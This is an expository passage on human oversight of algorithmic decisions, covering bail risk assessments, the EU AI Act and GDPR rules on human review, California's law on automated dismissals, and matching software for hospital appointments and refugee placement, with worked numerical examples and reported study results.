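The New York and mid-Atlantic studies used past decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which the judge saw a risk assessment at some bail hearings and not at others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment and the assessment alone.

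The Public Safety Assessment is much simpler than New York's algorithm. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information, including how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The choice doesn't fully determine who stays in jail, because some defendants pay their bail and some with a signature bond stay in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

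The table gives percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Assessment recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and assessment disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before. The assessment also did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. A decision counts as accurate here if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who would behave well with one, or requires cash bail from someone who would not.

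Random assignment allowed the researchers to measure this change despite selective labels. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants would return to court with a signature bond. Nobody knows this number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 62 of these people without the assessment and to 64 with it, the number who face needless cash bail falls from 18 to 16. If the unknown number were 75, it would fall from 13 to 11. The drop is two in both cases, so the researchers can calculate the improvement without knowing the total number of mistakes.

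Ben-Michael and colleagues couldn't measure the assessment alone as exactly, because it never made the decisions in the trial. When the judge and the assessment disagreed, the records show what defendants did if the judge gave a signature bond, but not what those required to post bail would have done without it. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that fitted the data. Even with this uncertainty, the assessment alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge, with or without its help, on both missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, although newer models might do better.

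This result does not necessarily contradict the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison also depends on the formula's threshold for acceptable risk, which was stricter than the judge's. That threshold may explain part of the assessment's poor result, and a more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better.

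The result also depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. The misclassification rate counts a needless bail requirement and a missed court date as equally bad. At 195 hearings decided without the assessment, the judge gave a signature bond where the assessment would have recommended bail. If 39 of those defendants missed court and 156 returned, following the assessment would have corrected 39 mistakes and added 156. It would still have been the better choice in those cases if a missed court date is more than four times as bad as needless bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a method for testing which relative weights would favour each arrangement, so that a court can apply its own.

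Another limit of their measure is that it counts bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave without it, even if bail would make no difference. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues separated people who would misbehave only if released from those who would misbehave whatever the judge decided. That distinction is closer to what a judge wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions, because nobody observes the same person under both decisions.

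### How a displayed score changes the judgement

Experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen suggest that seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk. The usual argument for showing scores to judges depends on the scores improving their predictions without changing their values. Green and Chen asked members of the public to make simulated bail and government loan decisions, some with a risk score and some without, and estimated how strongly each decision depended on the risk participants perceived. In the bail task, seeing a score made participants respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk. In the loan task, it made them more cautious in general.

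Suppose a participant without a score would detain 30% of people she thinks have a 20% risk and 45% of those she thinks have a 40% risk. With a score, she might still detain 30% of the first group but 60% of the second. Her estimates of risk are the same with or without the score, but with it she gives risk more weight against the harm of detention. More accurate predictions could then lead to decisions that she would have rejected before she saw the score. The participants were not judges, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain.

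Judges may also weigh the same kind of information differently for different defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a study in which judges read hypothetical cases, some with an estimate of the defendant's chance of reoffending. With the estimate, the probability of incarceration fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. The judges may have seen risk as a reason to be lenient with affluent defendants and severe with poorer ones.

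Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40% more common, even though, as McKay notes, the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that the recommendations make release less risky for judges by protecting them from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation.

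Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The elections seem to have changed what the judges stood to lose without helping them choose whom to detain.

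### How much discretion to leave judges

The case for limiting discretion is strongest in the mid-Atlantic city. Most judges there made worse predictions than the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct without jailing more people. The law also excludes most of the other goals that might have justified overrides. But another county couldn't assume its own tool would do as well. In Dane County, automatically following the tool's recommendations would have led to more mistakes than leaving the decisions to the judge.

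A court could allow overrides only by judges with a good record. This would keep the contribution of the best 10% of judges, but the court would need enough cases to tell skill from luck, and defendants might object that their judge had less authority than another in the same court. The court could also train the weaker judges to consider the facts that the better ones use. Angelova and colleagues recommend trying this, particularly for defendants' financial resources, but their survey can't show whether the training would work.

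Selective labels also make overrides hard to monitor. To apply Campagner and colleagues' 2026 condition for a useful human correction, described earlier, a court must count how often a judge is right when she insists on her own answer. It can do this when she releases someone against the algorithm's advice, because it can see whether he returns, but not when she detains someone whom the algorithm would have released. A tally of visible failures would therefore record only mistaken releases, which would give judges another reason to detain. Comparing judges who receive similar cases, or randomly withholding the score at some hearings as Dane County did, avoids much of this bias.

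Even if a court's algorithm were more accurate than every judge, people would still need to decide which outcomes count and how much risk justifies detention. A legislature could make these decisions in public instead of leaving them to a software supplier or to each judge, though goals fixed in advance may not suit every case.

Judges could then record which kind of disagreement led them to override the score. One judge may think that a defendant is less likely to miss court than predicted because he has just started treatment. A court can test that claim against what happens to many similar defendants. Another judge may accept the prediction but think that jail would do too much harm to the defendant's family. An appeal court or a legislature would have to consider that view, because records of missed court dates can't show how much harm to a family is acceptable.

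## Laws that require a person to review automated decisions

Few legislatures have set how much risk or harm is acceptable in decisions like bail. Several have instead required a person to review software's output. The European Union does this in its AI Act and its data protection law, and California did it for dismissals in September 2026. These laws specify who reviews a decision and what powers that person has, but not how often the reviewer must be right.

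### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples given by the law firm Paul, Weiss include recruitment, credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit-scoring category, so the bank's model for blocking card payments would probably not count as high-risk.

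Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, where appropriate and proportionate. The table applies the list to a loan officer who uses a credit score.

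| What the overseer must be able to do | What a loan officer might do |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | Notice that self-employed applicants have all scored badly since an update |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recognise that she tends to accept a score without reading the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "8" means an 8% chance of default or eighth place out of ten |
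| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Lend despite a poor score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt automatic refusals and send the applications to staff |

Article 14 names automation bias, but being aware of a bias does not remove it. The article doesn't name the opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, which lowered the clinicians' accuracy more than automation bias did in four of the seven studies described earlier. A provider could satisfy this part of the list by warning overseers not to trust the system too much, and some of them would then reject more of its right answers.

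A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name on a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person, according to Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two reviewers may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

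Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and two reviewers each wrongly confirm 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, only 10 false matches get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, as many as 100 do. Working separately stops one reviewer from copying the other, but it doesn't give them different evidence. Requiring both to agree also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct matches, the pair will reject between 5% and 10% of them. By adopting this rule, the legislators judged that a false identification is worse than a missed one. They allowed an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, although a false match can be especially harmful there.

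The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, it must tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The article lets the deployer organise its own staff and sets no limit on caseloads, so a reviewer with 200 files a day may have the authority to override a score but no time to find a reason to do so.

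Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amending regulation's preamble attributes compliance problems to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess systems (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

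### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

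Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying an employee to approve every output. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

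The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies it to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrow reading of Article 22, the score was still only a preparatory step and the lender made the decision.

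The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people could otherwise lose their protection. The agency would owe them no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The ruling makes the legal status of a prediction depend on how someone else uses it. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, while another also considers their savings and employment and refuses 60. Both banks use scores from the same SCHUFA formula, but the ruling clearly covers the score only at the first bank. The Court set no percentage of refusals as a threshold, so the score's status at the second bank is unsettled.

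The ruling also gives lenders a questionable incentive to have staff override the score often, because a bank could cite frequent overrides as evidence that its staff don't draw strongly on it. Staff who overrode the score at random would produce the same evidence while making the bank's lending worse. To show that people had contributed something, the bank would need to know what they considered and whether it was relevant. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported that these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

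### California's rule on dismissals

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, it forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, supervisors' evaluations and interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

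The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer learns from the file that the employee is on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to discipline or dismiss them.

Whether a reviewer catches an error can depend on which evidence she uses. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The enacted law lets her use the same data as the system. If a faulty clock recorded an employee as absent on days when he was at work, a reviewer who reread the clock's data would confirm the mistake, but one who asked the employee's supervisor would probably find it. Allegheny's screeners had similarly caught wrong scores by consulting records that the software fault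 had not affected.

After the decision, the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation among the remedies. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may avoid both the review and the notice by claiming that a manager's own impression was the main reason for a dismissal. The employee may then never learn that a score influenced the decision.

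The law is also narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and would have protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the experiments on displayed risk scores, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that people be able to override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people often can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He found little evidence that they could, and research generally showed that they struggled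 to judge an algorithm's accuracy and to correct its mistakes.

His other objection is that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a benefits office gives an employee 60 flagged claims to review in an eight-hour shift. She has at most eight minutes for each. If she wrongly stops a payment, the office can show that a trained employee with full authority approved the decision, although its managers set the workload and chose the software.

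Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for the EU's rules, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that staff have an override button and have attended a course, but only an experiment, such as one that hides known errors among routine cases, can show whether they use the button at the right times.

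Such evidence takes time to gather. The Colorado child-protection trial collected cases for 16 months, and an agency that updated its model every year would have to decide when to repeat the test. Green's proposal could also keep a worse process in place if nobody tests the decisions people already make without an algorithm. The bail judges whose overrides raised misconduct would not have passed such a test either. An agency could address this problem by testing its existing decisions alongside the proposed system, as the Colorado researchers did.

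### Professionals who oversaw a biased system

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with and without AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

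The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own biases still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

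Reviewers who are willing to override a biased system can still leave most of its bias in place. Suppose recruiters consider 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates, each with one man and one woman, and the system recommends the man in 70 pairs. If the recruiters reverse 20% of the recommendations for men and 20% of those for women, they override the system 20 times but still choose 62 men. If they had made all 20 overrides in pairs where the system recommended the man, they would have chosen 50 men and 50 women.

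Choosing the right 20 is hard because no single recommendation in this example looks discriminatory. As with the fault in Allegheny, the problem shows up only across many cases, so an employer has reason to audit the system's recommendations as a group. The experiment can't show how these professionals would behave with real applicants or an auditor watching, but it suggests that professional experience alone isn't enough.

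### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept all this evidence and still want a person involved. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe correcting errors as only one of several roles for that person. Others include justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it and protecting the dignity of those it affects. Experiments that count right answers do not measure how well people perform these other roles.

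Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is perhaps the easiest of these aims to defend. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan can explain what the records leave out, but needs a reviewer with the power to act on it. That information can make the decision more accurate. A challenge also has value when the decision stays the same, because a person who has heard the reasons can prepare a better application or go to court.

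The argument from dignity for human review doesn't depend on the reviewer correcting any decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. Software, unlike a judge, could never stand trial. People who care more about a correct result may reasonably disagree, especially those in jail because a judge predicted badly.

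Holding the employee in the benefits office responsible does little to improve the system if she can't change the software, reduce her caseload or delay a payment decision. For accountability to improve it, the managers who can do these things would have to answer for the results. An employee who approves a file in 20 seconds also gives the applicant no hearing and shows little respect for the applicant's dignity. Accountability, a hearing and respect for dignity are therefore better reasons to offer an appeal to someone with time and authority than to require a quick approval of every case. However, people who don't know their rights or can't spare the time won't appeal.

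### Is the output right, and is the action right?

The laws often require a person to review both a prediction and the choice that follows, without separating the two. The AI Act's two-person rule covers only the prediction that a face on camera belongs to a person on the list. That prediction is either right or wrong, but confirming it doesn't settle what to do about the person. The general power to override in Article 14 of the Act covers both the prediction and the choice, but the article gives no standard for when to use it. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person contest the decision. A loan applicant could therefore argue that her file includes a debt she has repaid, or she could accept the score and argue that the bank's cut-off is too strict.

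California's wording doesn't make clear whether a reviewer can block a decision she disagrees with when the output behind it is accurate. She has to corroborate "the decision", but the express ban on using an output depends on whether she can corroborate the output and whether it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Suppose the software correctly reports that an employee missed 12 days without permission, but the reviewer thinks a warning would be enough, rather than dismissal, after 15 years of good service. A court may have to decide whether the employer can dismiss the employee despite her objection.

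If one reviewer would dismiss a long-serving employee and another would not, rereading the employee's timecards won't show which reviewer is right. The employer has to decide how much long service counts, or accept that the outcome will depend on who reviews the case.

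## Assigning scarce places: how many decisions to leave to people

A scarce place given to one person is no longer available to anyone else, so an official who assigns refugees to towns or patients to appointments has to consider the whole list at once. This gets harder as the list grows. By contrast, an employer can usually dismiss one worker without changing what happens to the next.

Suppose Leyla and Omar arrive in Switzerland as refugees, and Bern and Geneva have one place each. A model predicts their chances of finding work.

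| | Bern | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Leyla | 60% | 50% |
| Omar | 55% | 20% |

Leyla is most likely to find a job in Bern, but if she goes there, Omar has to go to Geneva, and the expected number of jobs is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. If Leyla goes to Geneva and Omar to Bern, the expected number is 1.05. Matching software makes this comparison for everyone on the list. It predicts how likely each person is to make good use of each place, then finds the assignment with the highest total without overfilling any place.

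A case worker who saw only Leyla's file might think the software had made a mistake in recommending Geneva, because the reason is in Omar's file. According to *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023), such effects on other people are the main reason placement recommendations are hard to explain to case workers.

### CoMatch and the number of decisions to defer

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) proposed CoMatch, a system that assigns some people automatically and leaves the rest to a person. Given n people, it matches n − b and leaves b for the person to match. With 20 patients and b = 5, the software places 15, and a receptionist places the other five in the remaining slots.

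CoMatch makes the n − b matches with the highest total predicted success. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues call these the matches it is most confident in, but "confident" here refers to a high predicted chance of success, not to certainty about the outcome. A patient with a 95% chance of attending on Monday is a strong candidate for an automatic match, while one with a 5% chance in every slot is not, although the prediction is just as certain. The receptionist therefore tends to get the patients with the lowest predicted chances.

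The software also does not account for which places its matches leave for everyone else. If it made only one match in the refugee example, it would send Leyla to Bern, because 60% is the highest figure. Omar would then have to go to Geneva, the total would fall to 0.80, and the official could not raise it.

The best value of b depends on how good the software and the person are, so CoMatch learns it by trial. It handles each new list with one value of b, counts how many people made good use of their places, and chooses the next value with a standard rule called UCB1. The rule picks the value with the highest score, which is its average result so far plus a bonus that is larger for values with fewer trials. The bonus is √(2 log T / number of trials), where T is the total number of lists.

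For example, let T be 2,000 and let each result be the share of patients who attend. Suppose b = 15 has averaged 0.70 over 100 trials and b = 18 has averaged 0.65 over 10. The bonuses are 0.39 and 1.23, so the scores are 1.09 and 1.88, and the rule picks 18 next. The bonus for 18 shrinks with each trial, and if 18 keeps doing worse, the rule goes back to 15. The rule tests every value but uses the good ones most often.

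Because b can be anything from zero (the software alone) to the whole list (the person alone), the best b does at least as well, on average, as the better of those two options. Finding it takes many lists with quick results. A hospital knows within days whether a patient came, but an agency that measures refugees' employment over three years would have to wait far too long.

### Twenty patients in two minutes

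To test CoMatch, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues asked 800 online participants to assign patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten half-day slots with room for two patients each, which allows more than two quadrillion assignments. The participant had two minutes to place between 5 and 20 of the patients, and the software placed any others. A colour grid showed how likely each patient was to attend each slot, and a running score showed how good the current assignment was. Participants completed 6,400 tasks. The researchers then replayed the recorded answers to see which value of b the UCB1 rule would settle on.

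Results were best when b was 18, with people placing 18 of the 20 patients and the software placing the other two. Results declined when b was 19 or 20, probably because people ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with a 90-second limit, participants had left many tasks unfinished, and even with two minutes they left more patients unplaced as b rose. Those who finished every task got close to the best possible result even when they had to place all 20 patients.

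The researchers also divided participants by the quality of their assignments. In their main analysis, they placed any leftover patients at random in the free slots. In an alternative analysis, they left those patients without an appointment.

| Participants | Best b, leftover patients placed at random | Best b, leftover patients not placed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 15 | 15 |
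| Weakest 40% | 18 | 10 |

The strongest participants did best without the software. For the middle group, sharing the work was better than leaving it all to either side. The weakest group's best b of 18 is weak evidence that people who are bad at a task should do nearly all of it, because much of their apparent success came from the random placements. Suppose a participant has 18 patients and places 12 before time runs out. If the other six each have a 40% chance of attending a random slot, the computer adds 2.4 expected attendances to the participant's result. Without the random placements, the weakest participants did much worse than the software, and their best b fell to 10. Even in the main analysis, no value of b was reliably better for them than the others.

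The experiment favoured people by design. The software had only each patient's type, one of three, and used the average probability of coming for that type. For some types and slots, that average was 40% even though some patients would almost certainly come and others almost certainly wouldn't. Participants saw each patient's exact probability, which was meant to represent private information. Software with the same numbers could have found the best assignment almost at once, so the result shows the value of better information, not that people are better at matching. A hospital that could enter the missing facts into its software would have less reason to leave decisions to people.

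Participants also had no value judgements to make, because the score defined success. A real receptionist might give the Monday slot to a very ill patient with a 60% chance of attending instead of a healthier one with a 90% chance, which would be a mistake under this scoring.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the number of patients is also a poor measure of difficulty. Five patients with similar chances in every slot can be harder to place than ten with obvious best slots, though mixing up similar patients does less harm. The researchers suggest that future systems should choose which decisions to leave to people, as well as how many. CoMatch can't identify which patients a person knows something about. If a receptionist knows that a patient has moved away, but the software has already placed that patient, the receptionist can't use that information.

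### Narrowing the options instead

Software can also leave every decision to a person but limit the choices. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, using a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and the player tries to save as many as possible by putting out one burning tile each turn. The fire can then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there are more trees.

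An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, rates every available move on a scale from 0 to 1. The player may choose only moves rated within a margin ε (epsilon) of the highest rating. If three moves score 1.00, 0.95 and 0.60 and ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. An ε of 1 allows any move, and an ε of 0 almost always leaves only one. As with b in CoMatch, the researchers find the best setting by trial. They also add a little randomness to the cut-off so that results change smoothly with ε, which lets their search quickly discard whole ranges of poor settings.

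In the study, 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. With ε at about 0.1, they did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. This is complementarity, but the gain over the agent is small, and most of the improvement over unaided people came from the agent's ratings. If people alone lost 50 tiles in a game, for example, the agent would lose about 36 and the two together about 35.

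Players made this gain without needing to know when to trust the agent. The agent had the same view of the forest as the player, so private information can't explain the gain. It more likely arises because the agent's ratings are only estimates. When two moves have nearly the same rating, a person may notice which is better, and the limit prevents the person from making a much worse move.

The same limit would be a problem for an official who knows something important. Suppose software shows a placement officer the three most promising towns out of 26, but the only hospital that treats the refugee's rare illness is in the town ranked tenth. The officer would need to override the limit, which players in the experiment could not do. Straitouri and colleagues tested the method only in this one simple game, and they note that safety and fairness would need attention before anyone used it for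 serious decisions.

CoMatch gives a person fewer cases to decide, with all the remaining places open. Narrowing the options for each case leaves the number of cases unchanged, so it would be less help to an official who has an hour to read 200 files.

### Refugee placement with Annie and GeoMatch

Refugee agencies have used matching software for several years. One program, Annie MOORE, serves HIAS, an American resettlement agency whose staff previously did most of the matching by hand. According to *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021), the program learns from past placements and recommends the assignment with the highest expected number of employed refugees. Its developers deferred to the agency's staff in designing it.

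Officers may know things that an employment model leaves out. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2019) describes how American agencies place refugees who have relatives in the country as close to those relatives as possible. For other refugees, officers consider nationality, family structure and medical needs, and ask local offices whether they can take the family. An office may have no interpreter for the family's language, for instance.

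Refugees also arrive over time, so an agency has to place people before it knows who will come next. If Leyla arrives a week before Omar, an officer who looks only at that week's list will send her to Bern and leave Omar with Geneva. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, developed a version of Annie that saves places for people likely to need them later. It achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect hindsight, compared with less than 90% for methods that mostly consider the current arrivals. These figures measure how well the software plans if the predicted chances of employment are right, not how many refugees found work because of it.

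GeoMatch, developed at Stanford University's Immigration Policy Lab, also predicts employment and recommends a location. Until 2026, the published evidence for both programs came from backtests, in which researchers estimate what would have happened if past refugees had gone where the software recommended. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains how a backtest can mislead. Suppose a refugee has a 20% chance of finding work in any town, but random errors make the model's estimates vary from 12% to 28%. The software picks the town with the 28% estimate, and a backtest that relies on the same estimates reports a gain of eight percentage points that doesn't exist. In the paper's simulations, placement had no effect on employment, but backtests based on the models' own predictions still reported improvements.

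Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, checked GeoMatch's estimated gains in the United States with several methods, including one the critics accept as unbiased. The gains stayed about the same size and were statistically significant in most cases. This makes it more likely that the gains are real, but a field trial is better evidence because it measures what happened to people after they were placed.

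### The Swiss field trial

In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first such trial of refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly divided refugee cases, each an individual or a family, into two groups. The AI tool GeoMatch recommended one of Switzerland's 26 cantons, or regions, for each case in one group, and a computer recommended a random canton for each case in the other. Placement officers made the final decision in both groups and did not know where a recommendation came from.

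Both groups had the same quotas for each canton and for the main nationalities. GeoMatch could therefore only change who went to each canton, so it couldn't improve its results by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

The analysis covered 2,000 cases. Without GeoMatch, adults worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. With it, the share was 2.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33). Three years after placement, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of cases without GeoMatch, and the share was 5.2 points higher with it. The benefit appeared mainly among people placed in 2022 and 2023, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. The models were trained on employment data from before the pandemic, which may explain why they did little for earlier arrivals.

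An earlier backtest had predicted a larger gain, of 11 points in third-year employment, whereas the closest figure in the trial is 4.6 points. Bansak and colleagues point out that the backtest had no nationality quotas, considered a whole year's arrivals at once and used more information about each person. For the 2022 and 2023 arrivals, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points from the placements that officers actually made, and the measured gain was 3.9. The trial's tighter rules therefore probably explain much of the shortfall from the backtest. The team that built GeoMatch also ran the trial, but random assignment, blinding and official employment records limited the team's influence on the result.

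The trial compared GeoMatch with a random draw, not with officers' own judgement about where people would find work. The draw was a fair stand-in for Swiss practice, in which officers distribute refugees by quota without meeting them. The software might add less at an agency such as HIAS, where staff used to weigh each placement themselves. Annie has had no comparable trial.

Officers followed 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones, so the high rate doesn't by itself show trust in a good model or automation bias. They evidently weren't checking whether a canton offered good job prospects, and they had little information to check it with, since the Swiss register doesn't record education, work experience or knowledge of the local language. When they explained an override, the reason was often a family tie, a rule on reuniting families or a medical need.

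Officers had also screened the cases before the software ran. The trial included only cases that could go to any canton, about a third of the adults placed through the authority's fast-track procedure. Most people with medical needs or close relatives in a particular canton never reached GeoMatch. The authority thus left cases to officers for a stated reason, whereas CoMatch would have left them the cases with low predicted success. The screening may be why officers needed to override GeoMatch so rarely.

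### How workload and private information move the boundary

An officer's private information is useful only if she has time to find it. Suppose she has two hours for 60 cases, and six of them involve a relevant fact that the software lacks, such as an illness that only one hospital treats. She always finds the fact if she reads the file for six minutes, but only a third of the time if she reads it for two.

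| How she spends the two hours | Files read | Relevant facts found |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every file | 60 | 2 |
| Six minutes on 20 files chosen at random | 20 | 2 |
| Six minutes on 20 files that mention relatives or illness | 20 | 5, if those files include five of the six |

Giving the caseworker fewer cases helps only if someone can identify the files that are likely to contain private information. If the caseload doubles and she gets no more time, she has to leave more cases to the software, so it matters even more which ones she reads.

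A burst of placements can also overburden the local case workers who help refugees after placement, according to *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (2024). A placement officer might learn of this in a phone call, but if offices report their caseloads, software can spread out the arrivals itself. The software can take into account much of what else officers know too, such as a refugee's relatives or medical needs, once the agency records it. Officers can then concentrate on facts that nobody has recorded.

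As with bail, an override may correct a prediction or reflect a different goal. Suppose Omar's sister lives in Geneva. An officer could send him there and Leyla to Bern, which would reduce the expected number of jobs from 1.05 to 0.80 by the software's figures. If his sister's help raised his chance of finding work in Geneva from 20% to 50%, the total would be 1.10, and the override would increase expected employment. If she made no difference to his chance, the officer would have to decide whether living near her was worth an expected loss of a quarter of a job. Swiss placement rules partly settle this in advance by making an exception for close family ties.

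## Choosing what an allocation algorithm should favour

Matching software can estimate that placing Omar near his sister would lower expected employment by a quarter of a job, but someone has to decide whether that is too much. An officer could decide this for each family. Since working out how much each outcome is worth takes time, an agency may prefer to set its priorities once and have an algorithm apply them to every case. The agency then has to turn people's priorities into numbers without distorting them.

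### From choices to weights

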